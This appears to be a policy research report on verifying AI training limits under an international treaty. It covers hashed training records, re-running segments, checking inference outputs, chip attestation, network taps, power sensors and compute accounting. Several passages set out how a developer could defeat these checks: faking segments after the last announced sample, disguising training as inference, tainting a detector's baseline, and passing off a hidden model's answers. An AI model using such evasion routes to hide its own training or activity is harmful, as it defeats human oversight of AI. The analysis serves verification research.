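Re-execution relies on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore commit to the contents of a secret file by publishing its hash. If the developer later reveals the file, anyone can confirm that it is the same one.

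An audit would then go roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the code, the data, the settings and the seed, a number that determines every "random" choice the software makes.
2. During training, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's parameters and everything else needed to resume from that point. The developer publishes a hash of each one. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
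3. Once the developer has committed to the whole run, the verifier picks segments at random.
4. The developer supplies the checkpoints and data for those segments, and the verifier confirms that they match the published hashes.
5. On trusted machines, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, repeats the training steps, and measures how far the result is from the checkpoint at the end.

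A developer can commit to thousands of checkpoints by publishing a single hash. Software hashes each file, then hashes the results together in pairs until only one hash is left (a Merkle tree).

According to Choi and colleagues, a good record must be both faithful, meaning that the declared steps produce the declared checkpoints, and unique, meaning that the developer can't find a different, innocent-looking record that leads to the same model. Re-running segments tests only faithfulness. For example, a developer could claim that its finished model was the random starting point and that no training had happened. There would be no segments to re-run, so the verifier would need another way to reject the claim.

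### From ownership disputes to arms control

The method began as a way to settle who owned a model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) considered a thief who steals a finished model and tries to fake a training record with less computation than honest training would take. They argued that working backwards from the finished parameters takes at least as much computation as training.

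"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" tested this kind of check on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. Saving a checkpoint about once per epoch (one pass through the training data) was enough, because a re-run segment ended much closer to the recorded checkpoint than two independently trained models are to each other. To save computation, the verifier re-ran only the segments with the largest weight changes in each epoch, where a forgery was expected to be easiest to spot. Other researchers later forged records that passed these checks, using less computation than honest training.

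A government hiding a violation is harder to catch than a thief because it carried out the real training, knows the true record, and might be willing to use twice the compute to conceal what it did. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) therefore proposed tying the record to the hardware. At random moments, each chip would save a copy of the part of the model in its memory and keep a hash of it. The developer would have to produce a training record that accounted for every snapshot. It would commit to its data and settings before training, so it couldn't tailor them to the snapshots.

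Shavit also wanted a public random-number generator to set the starting parameters. Otherwise a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one ended. Shavit ran no experiments to test the design and left open the central problem of finding an efficient check that a well-funded cheater couldn't fool.

Choi and colleagues worked on the data part of that problem. Their scheme derives the seed from a hash of the entire dataset, and the seed fixes both the starting parameters and the order of the training data. If the developer later changes one document in the declared dataset, the order changes completely and no longer matches the checkpoints.

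They also found a way to test whether a model was trained on the declared data using little compute. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and the advantage is greatest at the next checkpoint. The effect was clear in a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, even when they tested only 1% of the data. At that sampling rate, their new tests would use 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any segments the verifier re-runs. The tests detected records that spliced two runs together and records with invented checkpoints.

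However, this test can't reveal undeclared extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which text to try. Re-running the segment can expose such additions. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one segment of ordinary web text, the re-run gave a noticeably different checkpoint. The verifier still has to pick the right segment, and could miss a modest addition to a few segments. The method therefore can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, since planting one may take very little data.

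More recent work has moved closer to commercial language models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional re-runs, and tests this method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies a similar approach to outsourced fine-tuning, using measurements from the run to choose which parts to repeat. A trillion-parameter model is still 500 times the size of the largest model tested in *Training Witnesses*.

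### How many segments to check

The sampling formula for missing chips also works for false segments. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k segments at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks will catch at least one about 95% of the time. In general, a 95% chance of catching one takes about 3/f checks, however many segments the run has.

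The table applies this to a run of 10^26 FLOP divided into 10,000 equal segments. It assumes that the developer skipped the false segments and used the chips for something else. The numbers of checks are slightly too high, because a verifier wouldn't check the same segment twice.

| Share of segments that are false | Compute freed for other work (FLOP) | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Share of the run repeated |
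|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^25 | 29 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 10^24 | 299 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 10^23 | 2,995 | 30% |

Repeating 3% of the 32,000-chip run would take 1,000 similar chips 86 days. Dividing the run into 100,000 shorter segments would cut the time to less than nine days, but the developer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints. For a trillion-parameter model, one checkpoint takes about 12 terabytes (three four-byte numbers per parameter), so 100,000 of them would require 1.2 million terabytes.

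In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on small networks with at most 500,000 parameters. They faked the last part of each run and checked ten segments. With 10% of a run faked, the formula predicts that at most 35% of fakes pass, but between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of network. With 30% faked, 2–4% passed, and with half faked, none did.

In 21 of the 22 cases behind the 49%, chance alone kept all ten draws from landing on a fake segment. In the other case, a draw landed on the segment in which real training had stopped, but the first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine and the error was small enough to pass. The formula assumes that re-running a fake segment always exposes it. If re-running exposes it with probability d, f becomes f × d, so a test that works half the time needs about twice as many checks.

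The draws also have to be independent. If the verifier checked 300 consecutive segments and the false ones were all in another part of the run, the 300 checks would be little more useful than one. Drawing each segment separately at random avoids this problem, wherever the false segments are.

The developer must not learn which segments the verifier will check until it has committed to the whole run. This conflicts with saving storage. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, some of the randomly chosen segments are announced after each epoch so that the developer can delete the other checkpoints, which reduces storage by a factor of 5–17. But they point out that once the last chosen segment has been announced, the developer can fake everything that follows without being caught. They suggest deciding separately for each segment whether to check it, so that earlier choices give no information about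 later ones.

The commitments also need to form a chain. Each segment has to start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, and the last checkpoint has to be the model the developer uses. Otherwise the developer could present an accurate record of one run and deploy a model from another.

Checking a random sample of training segments is likely to catch widespread cheating but can easily miss a single false segment. If auditors check 300 of 10,000 segments and only one is false, they have a 3% chance of finding it.

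### Why honest re-runs don't match exactly

More checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If an honest segment failed its check 1% of the time, 300 checks would raise at least one false alarm in 95% of honest runs. To keep that figure below 5%, an honest segment would have to fail no more than about once in 6,000 checks. That rate is hard to achieve because honest re-runs rarely give exactly the same numbers.

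Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the format can't hold 100,000,001. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. AI chips add up many numbers in parallel, and different chip models group them differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which the same computation produces 0 on Nvidia's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100.

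Results can vary even on one type of chip. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran the same input through a large Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different outputs.

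In training, these differences build up because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Jia and colleagues repeated an entire ResNet-20 run with the same starting parameters and the same order of data. The resulting model was 96% as far from the original as an unrelated model would be, compared with only 0.1% after a single step. Checking short segments works because the verifier restarts from a recorded checkpoint each time, before the differences have grown.

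A verifier can allow for the remaining noise by setting a tolerance based on re-runs of segments of its own training. The tolerance must be loose enough for honest developers to pass but tight enough to catch cheating. For Nguyen and colleagues' noisiest network, it ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance that the parameters moved during the segment. Their verifier also trained a full reference model, so the procedure took 1.5–2.3 times as much computation as retraining. That is practical for a tiny network but not for a frontier model, so a treaty verifier would have to set its tolerance from short test runs.

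It may be possible to remove the noise instead. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method that rounds intermediate results so that small differences between chips disappear. The method produced identical models on three types of Nvidia chip when training ResNet-50 and fine-tuning GPT-2. If honest reruns match exactly, the verifier doesn't have to allow for small differences and can treat any mismatch as suspicious.

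Developers might resist changes to their arithmetic, though. When Jia and colleagues used a software library's standard settings for reproducible training, training became much slower and accuracy fell by more than one percentage point. The settings halved the reproduction error for ResNet-20 but didn't reduce it for ResNet-50. Whichever approach it takes, the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce the developer's segments, which may be hard to get if the developer uses its own proprietary chips.

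### Checking generated text

Inference needs a different test, because a tiny rounding difference can change one token and then all the text after it. *DiFR*, short for "divergence from reference", avoids this problem by checking each token separately.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. In a common sampling method, the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the noise exactly. The verifier doesn't generate the text again. It runs the provider's complete output through a trusted copy of the model, which calculates the scores at all positions together and so works faster than ordinary generation. Because each position uses the provider's own preceding text, one changed token doesn't derail the rest. At each position the verifier calculates:

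gap = (s_v + T × g_v) − (s_p + T × g_p)

Here, s is a token's score, g is its random noise, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls the amount of randomness. The subscript v marks the token the verifier would have picked, and p marks the one the provider reported. When the two tokens match, the gap is zero. They matched more than 98% of the time in honest runs. Rounding causes occasional gaps, usually small ones. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the normal range for honest machines.

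Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. With 300 tokens, it could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly compressed the model's parameters to 4-bit numbers, a common way to save money. Storing the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers is a subtler change, and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A second version of the method compares short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and needed two tokens to detect the 4-bit compression.

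Differences in hardware weakened the test. For the 30-billion-parameter model, honest outputs from two types of Nvidia chip varied so much that the standard score couldn't reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. It could detect the change when the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software. A different way of combining the gaps also helped.

The tests mostly covered shortcuts and mistakes that a commercial provider might make. They included one simple disguise, adjusting the temperature to make a compressed model look normal, which fooled an older statistical test but not *DiFR*. A government would have more time and money to look for a better disguise.

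### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its training data during the run, so the developer can't publish a hash of the data beforehand. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to this kind of training, and Shavit identified the same gap. This is a bigger problem now than in 2023, because reinforcement learning has become an important part of frontier training.

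A natural adaptation would be for the developer to commit to one round at a time. It would publish hashes of the current checkpoint, the model's attempts at each task and their scores, followed by a hash of the updated model. The verifier could sample from all of these. It would check the update by ordinary re-execution and use a test like *DiFR* to check that the declared model wrote the attempts. If the grader is a program or a fixed model, the verifier could rerun the grading too.

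Some parts of such a check already exist. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system in which separate contributors generate the model's attempts at training problems. They attach a four-byte fingerprint of the model's internal state to each token, and validators use it to check that the attempts came from the current checkpoint, with some tolerance for differences between chips. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics and programming.

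Karvonen and colleagues explain that fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A developer could take answers from a stronger, undeclared model, run them through the declared one to get valid fingerprints, and train on them. The declared model would then gain some of the hidden model's abilities, and the record would look fine. Checking the tokens against a known seed should catch this, because another model's choices would produce large gaps. The developer would need to commit to the seeds beforehand. Otherwise, it could generate many sets of attempts and declare only the ones it liked.

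Tasks that involve the outside world are harder to check. If a model searches the web during training, a verifier who repeats the search months later may get different pages. The verifier therefore has to rely on the recorded results, which the developer could have fabricated to include undeclared training data. None of these methods solves that problem, although independent records of the data centre's network traffic might help.

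### Keeping the model secret

Choi and colleagues assumed that the verifier could see the developer's data, code and parameters and would keep them safe, but rival states wouldn't accept that arrangement. Shavit proposed a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would load its files there, and the cluster would confirm that they matched the published hashes, repeat the chosen segments and report only whether the run passed. It could also test whether the model and its data complied with the treaty.

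*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using a similar cluster to check records from network taps. Both sides must trust the cluster for these designs to protect secrets, and they must trust the devices that made the records for the checks to be reliable.

Cryptography could in principle make the cluster unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Four of the eight treaty proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares include some form of cryptographic proof of training. For now, the proofs are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 30 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, or roughly 41 days for a 2,000-token answer.

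*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) still describes the proofs as requiring a lot of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long it would take to prove the training of models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it does so by timing individual operations on artificial data and adding up the results, which is easier than proving a complete run.

### Runs that nobody declared

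Suppose a developer has 64,000 chips and uses half of them for a declared run of 10^26 FLOP. It records that run honestly and trains a forbidden model on the other half. Every segment the verifier repeats will match, so the check won't reveal the forbidden model. Shavit acknowledged this limit when suggesting that companies start publishing hashed training records, noting that the records wouldn't prove a company had no other models.

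Re-execution can still help expose undeclared work at a known site. By repeating a segment on the same type of chip, the verifier learns how quickly the work can be done. A developer would then struggle to claim that a job kept 64,000 chips busy when 32,000 could have finished it in the same time. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring a declared training history for any model in large-scale use, so that a developer could not openly serve a secretly trained model from a declared data centre. But the verifier has no record to repeat if the forbidden run takes place on chips it doesn't know about.

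## Can rivals trust the chips and measuring devices?

A verifier needs readings from the machines themselves to learn whether a known data centre did any undeclared work, so both sides care who made the equipment. The prover worries that a foreign device in its server hall will copy its models or sabotage its chips. The verifier worries that the prover will feed the device false readings, or that a chip designed in the prover's country will report whatever that country's government wants.

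Taking chips apart to inspect them can miss sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping a random sample of chips layer by layer and comparing scans with the published design. But Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout alone, so even inspection with an electron microscope would almost certainly miss the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore recommends that each side rely only on its own chips.

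### Security features inside the chip

Some AI chips already have three security features that could be used to make them record their own work. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its basic software carries an approved digital signature. Confidential computing isolates and encrypts a job so that whoever runs the machine can't read or alter it. With attestation, the chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement of what software it is running.

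Baker and colleagues combine these features into "workload certificates". The developer labels each job as training or inference and states where in memory the model and data will be stored. Approved system software checks the labels, and the chip signs the result. The chip also keeps a count of its certificates that can only go up, for example by burning tiny fuses, so the developer can't delete a certificate unnoticed. Each time the verifier asks for the count, it sends a fresh random number that the chip must include in its signed reply, so the developer can't replay an old answer.

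Verification by the chip itself could be the most precise method, because the chip handles the code and data directly, while outside devices have to infer them. It also requires the most trust. If a Chinese data centre used chips designed by Huawei, an American verifier would have to rely on signatures from a Chinese company's product.

Chip security features have a poor record even without a hostile government attacking them. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related features. Engineers often can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times that many frontier AI chips. States therefore probably couldn't rely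 on existing chips to check each other's training runs, though the chips could support early trials.

Even on a perfectly secure chip, a developer could disguise a forbidden model as ordinary data, and the system software currently has no reliable way to recognise it.

Chips could also be designed to run only with a regularly renewed licence. That would disable hidden clusters as well as known ones, but whoever issues the licences could shut down a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which the prover licenses its own chips, using a small set of licensing chips. The verifier would monitor those licensing chips and see every licence issued, but couldn't block any.

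### Network taps

How much a network tap can copy depends on where it sits. Links between chips carry terabytes a second over proprietary hardware, so tapping them would require redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and use more open designs, but tapping them reveals less. Even there, a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds.

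Someone then has to work out from the captured data whether the cluster ran only the declared program, a problem Baker and colleagues call unsolved. Confidential computing, a security feature in the servers' chips, can make this harder because a tap may record only encrypted data unless the prover shares its keys.

Cankaya's design tries to make taps acceptable to both sides by sending out only hashes, the short fingerprints that also secure training records:

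1. The verifier's tap hashes everything that enters or leaves a group of servers.
2. A glass splitter sends the same hashes to the prover, who recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic. If the tap sent anything else, the prover would notice.
3. The prover's equipment retransmits the hashes, which removes any message hidden in their timing or in the light signal. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that they arrived unchanged.
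4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover loads the matching data into a sealed computer room inside its own data centre.
5. Separate computers from the prover, the verifier and a third party repeat the work and compare their verdicts before the room releases a result.

Each government trusts its own computers, and both need to inspect only simple optical parts. The fast AI chips in the sealed room don't need to be trustworthy either. A small secure device gives each chip the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip can't produce a matching answer without doing the calculation.

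The taps should fit existing servers, and Cankaya wants them to cost less than 10% of the hardware they monitor, ideally less than 1%. Similar devices are already used commercially. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, has 60 of them recording its traffic, but it isn't trying to deceive them, as an audited AI developer might.

This design is easier to apply to inference than to training. A few hundred chips can serve a model together, and little more than text crosses the boundary. A training run uses far more chips, so the verifier has to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap very heavy traffic inside it. Engineers also don't know how much of the other traffic, such as staff logins and file transfers, they can explain. They still have to work out how to install and power the taps securely, and how to raise an alarm that a hostile government can't block.

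Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would go further by putting a secure processor next to each AI chip. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips it exchanges data with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Early proposals emphasised servers that block forbidden work, while a later one focuses more on network taps.

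Both sides would have to trust the FlexHEG processor, so Cankaya's objection to shared chips applies to it too. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could add one version of it to existing chips, but in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the framework as in an early design stage.

### Power meters and other sensors

Power meters are much simpler. A verifier can clamp a probe around a chip's power cable without opening the chip or seeing its software, and the operator can change the reading only by tampering with the probe or changing the work. Thermometers and electromagnetic sensors could add evidence. The verifier has to trust that nobody has altered its sensors, so the sensors need sealed housings, cameras and regular inspection.

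The prover has to trust the measuring devices too, because a sensitive enough sensor can also be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, cite earlier work that recovered the structure and parameters of neural networks from physical signals. In their own experiment, most of the useful information was in slow changes, below about 20,000 cycles a second, and their results barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256. An agreement could therefore specify slow sensors and keep the recordings on site. This would give a spy less information, but the experiment didn't measure how much would still leak.

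Sensors work with existing chips, but precise readings might require one sensor per chip, which would mean millions of sensors. Putting one on each server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

### Telling training from inference

Power readings can distinguish training from inference. In training, thousands of chips go through each step together, so their power use rises and falls in unison, whereas inference consists of many separate requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training came within about 3% of the maximum power rating and inference within about 21%. Training can also be recognised on a single chip, because its power use drops briefly during parameter updates, when it is mostly moving data to and from memory.

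Network traffic differs even more. A group of chips that writes a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs to send out only 4 megabytes a second. A full update to a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, is 2 terabytes and would take nearly six days to send at that rate. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group but a very slow one to the outside. Newer training methods weaken this limit by compressing updates and exchanging them less often. A restricted group could also still write practice attempts for a model being trained elsewhere by reinforcement learning, since those are only text.

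Several experiments in 2026 measured how well a verifier could tell the two kinds of work apart. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that chips report about themselves, such as power and temperature. Rahman and Tajdari collected data from 93 training jobs (59 of which they had disguised), 40 inference jobs and 19 unrelated jobs. Detection was about 98% accurate overall, but only 43% accurate for the hardest disguise. The operator's software controls these readings, so a cheating operator could replay readings recorded during an innocent job.

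Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that weakness by clamping their own probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs, and their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. They then tried four ways to disguise training. The most effective was to train only a small add-on to the model (LoRA) and hide the updates among ordinary inference. The classifier detected this 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for a brief drop in power raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so someone cheating would need more chips or more time.

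A classifier may fail against a disguise that its designers didn't think of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a detector that learns what the permitted work looks like and flags everything else. In a test on an H200 with a small model of 168 million parameters, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden by five disguises. It also caught all 188 episodes of training mixed into ordinary inference, typically after three seconds.

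However, the prover runs the chips while the verifier records the permitted work, so the prover could cheat during the recording. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm level made the detector miss the best-hidden run completely. The added training raised no extra alarms, so the verifier would have had no warning. Testing the detector with undisguised training didn't expose the problem either, because the detector still caught that training. The verifier would have to witness the original recordings and test the detector with well-disguised training.

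False alarms are another difficulty. Kimpson's detector raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. An inspectorate would need to combine signals from many chips before sending anyone to investigate, and the parties would have to agree on how to tell a fault from a violation.

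*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the regular pattern of training steps in the power supply of a whole data centre, but it used simulated data. The disguises didn't adapt to the paper's detector, whereas a government's would. The current-probe experiments didn't test a frontier model or a large cluster.

If a treaty allows some training, distinguishing training from inference is not enough, even if done perfectly. The verifier also has to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones, and both show the activity pattern of training. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference because it consists largely of inference. Baker and colleagues consider the method too coarse to verify any of their four claims by itself.

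### Accounting for every chip-hour

In compute accounting, the verifier estimates how much work the chips did, or could have done, subtracts the declared work it has confirmed, and asks the prover to explain the rest. This method doesn't depend on recognising the forbidden work.

If an H100 performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, as assumed throughout this report, 32,000 of them can perform about 4×10^26 FLOP in a year. If 5% of that remains unexplained, it could hide a training run of about 2×10^25 FLOP. That is twice the EU's threshold and twenty times MIRI's cap, but only a fifth of California's threshold.

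The largest gap a verifier can tolerate is the size of the forbidden run divided by the total computation all the chips could do in the period. The table shows this limit for one year.

| Forbidden run (FLOP) | 32,000 chips | 320,000 chips | 3.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.25% | 0.025% | 0.0025% |
| 10^25 | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| 10^26 | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |

The required precision depends on how many chips a country has in total, since a cheat could combine small gaps from many sites. Each time the country's computing power doubles, the tolerable gap halves. If more efficient algorithms meant the limit had to be lowered, the tolerable gap would shrink further. Baker and colleagues therefore expect external sensors to be most useful early in an agreement, while countries have fewer chips and a dangerous model takes more compute to train.

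They describe three ways to do the accounting. The simplest is to count the hours that the chips were active and assume that the declared work ran efficiently, but small errors in the assumed efficiency matter. An honest developer who trains a 10^26 FLOP model at 40% utilisation uses about 69 million chip-hours. A verifier who thinks 42% was achievable will expect only 66 million, about 5% fewer. If the developer achieves 42% and the verifier assumes 40%, the developer can hide about 3 million chip-hours of other work.

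A verifier can also estimate the number of operations from power use, but the relationship between the two varies with the type of work, the chip's speed and the weather. Meta's throughput while training its Llama 3 model varied by 1–2% with the time of day. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, derives an upper limit on the amount of hidden work consistent with a power recording. Kimpson reports that this limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can also re-run the declared work.

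The remaining option is to accept only chip-hours whose physical signature matches a confirmed job. That might expose a developer who had found a faster method and kept it secret. A cheating developer could respond by doing the declared work in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual signature, and researchers would need to test how feasible that is.

More precise meters won't correct an error they all share. Suppose each of 32,000 meters has an independent random error of 10%. Averaging reduces the error to about 0.06%, which is good enough for most of the table. But if every estimate is 10% too low because the verifier misjudged the chips' efficiency, averaging doesn't help. Re-running the declared work on the same type of chip would therefore probably help more than buying more precise meters.

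A verifier could also leave no memory for hidden work by filling spare memory with random data and asking for pieces of it without warning. A server that holds the data can fetch it in about 100 billionths of a second. Fetching it from another server takes at least ten times as long, and the delay could reveal that the first server had used its memory for something else. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can measure this difference.

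### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

Two companies are trying to turn these ideas into working systems. One of them, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, is building a pilot that combines network taps with *DiFR*, the method for checking generated text, on a rack of H200s. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published by Amodo, also lists work on power analysis and on wiping memory. Amodo has published no results from the pilot.

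Lucid Computing, a start-up, is setting up a testbed at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100s each, which will run the institute's real work. The first system is meant to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them, and which model they have loaded. It combines attestation, power readings and network monitoring, so a cheat would have to defeat several of them at once.

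The institute will supply a red team that will try to cheat by forging attestations and power readings, smuggling data through the network and tampering with the hardware. Lucid won't see the test plan in advance, and the two parties must agree before testing begins on how to publish the results, including failures. These are good rules, because a builder who chose the attacks could avoid the ones that would work. The project will last 18 months and has no results yet.

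Lucid aims to estimate compute from power with an error of no more than 10%. If a 10% error were the same on every chip, an operator with 32,000 chips could hide 4×10^25 FLOP a year, four times the EU threshold. Meeting the target would be useful progress, but power readings alone would still be too imprecise for most of the limits in the table. Lucid says the system is not "treaty-grade" and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from 16 chips to 100,000.

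Both companies have an interest in persuading governments that verification is possible and worth funding. Amodo also supplied the H200 for Kimpson's experiment and for Gargiulo and Kulp's, so the best published measurements come from equipment supplied by a company with that interest. The measurements may still be correct, and the data from both experiments are public, but another laboratory should repeat the experiments on different hardware.

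Both companies acknowledge that much is still missing. According to Lucid, Amodo reviewed the field and found good progress on algorithms but rated several practical tasks as off track, including physical security, secure computers for re-running work, and ways to confirm that someone has installed a tap correctly. Red-team testing of systems for re-running work hadn't started.

### Can inspectors stand in for the technology?

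Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. They are right about some tasks, such as counting chips, watching the doors and checking that nobody has rewired a tap. Inspectors can also make up for weak tamper-proofing. A seal that shows when it has been opened is useful only if someone checks it, and Cankaya doubts that any enclosure will reliably keep out a capable government in the near future. The design therefore assumes cameras, sensors or guards for as long as the equipment is in use. Because inspectors could be spies, the prover would escort them, as host countries do in nuclear inspections.

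An inspector can't tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it. The inspector could ask to read the code and copy the model, but the side being inspected fears giving that access, and the operator could load a different job after the visit. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assumed that states could not count on such access, and concluded that rules about what data centres compute are not verifiable today but could become so after a few years of serious work. Their scheme needs special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Scher and Thiergart also accept that most of the methods they describe need years of research.

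Inspection can replace much of the technology if states accept a less selective rule. An inspector can confirm that chips are switched off, or that a group of 128 chips has only a slow connection to the outside. MIRI's draft uses this approach when it requires chips that inspectors can't check to stay off. This approach also stops legitimate work. Enforcing an agreement that lets companies keep training up to a limit requires distinguishing one job from another, and adding more inspectors doesn't make that possible.

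## Does counting compute still capture what matters?

Thresholds on training compute assume that the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most compute. That assumption stopped being safe in 2026. If a dangerous model takes fewer operations to train than the threshold, the rule won't cover it, even if inspectors measure every operation perfectly.

### Frontier models under 10^26 FLOP

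The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically overestimated their compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the totals cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so Anthropic didn't get a low figure by leaving out the later stages.

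Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, also reports his prediction that even a developer that did not limit its own research speed might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A company's total compute may therefore matter more than the size of any single run.

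This is awkward for laws that use 10^26, including New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above the threshold stays covered, but releasing a new model below it doesn't trigger a transparency report. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also complained that relying on this threshold alone had left July's Hugging Face incident outside the rules. The EU's threshold of 10^25 looks better. Raising it to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues advise, would now remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the year's Claude models.

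Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes it easier to believe the recommendation is sincere.

The problem is more serious for a treaty. A state that promised not to train above 10^26 FLOP could build a model as capable as some of Anthropic's best without breaking its promise, and even flawless inspectors would find only that it had complied. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would still forbid such a model, unless its developer trained it with less than a hundredth of the compute that the higher limit allows.

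Vladimir Nesov gave backslashN a reasonable reply. Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so the largest ones, Fable and Mythos, may well exceed 10^26 FLOP. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and guesses that this year's new methods cut the compute required by a factor of about three. A developer would then still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match the newer Fable 5.2.

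Other companies also seem to use more compute. Our World in Data reports that Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, the highest estimate in Epoch's database. But outsiders got Anthropic's figures wrong. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

The unit is also less precise than it looks. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI does not adjust for number formats, so it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although the 8-bit operation takes fewer computing resources and is less exact. A treaty would have to specify how to count different formats, because a developer's choice of format changes how much useful training fits under a limit.

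Nesov is probably right about the largest models today. How long that helps depends on how fast the compute they need is falling.

### From 32,000 chips to 900

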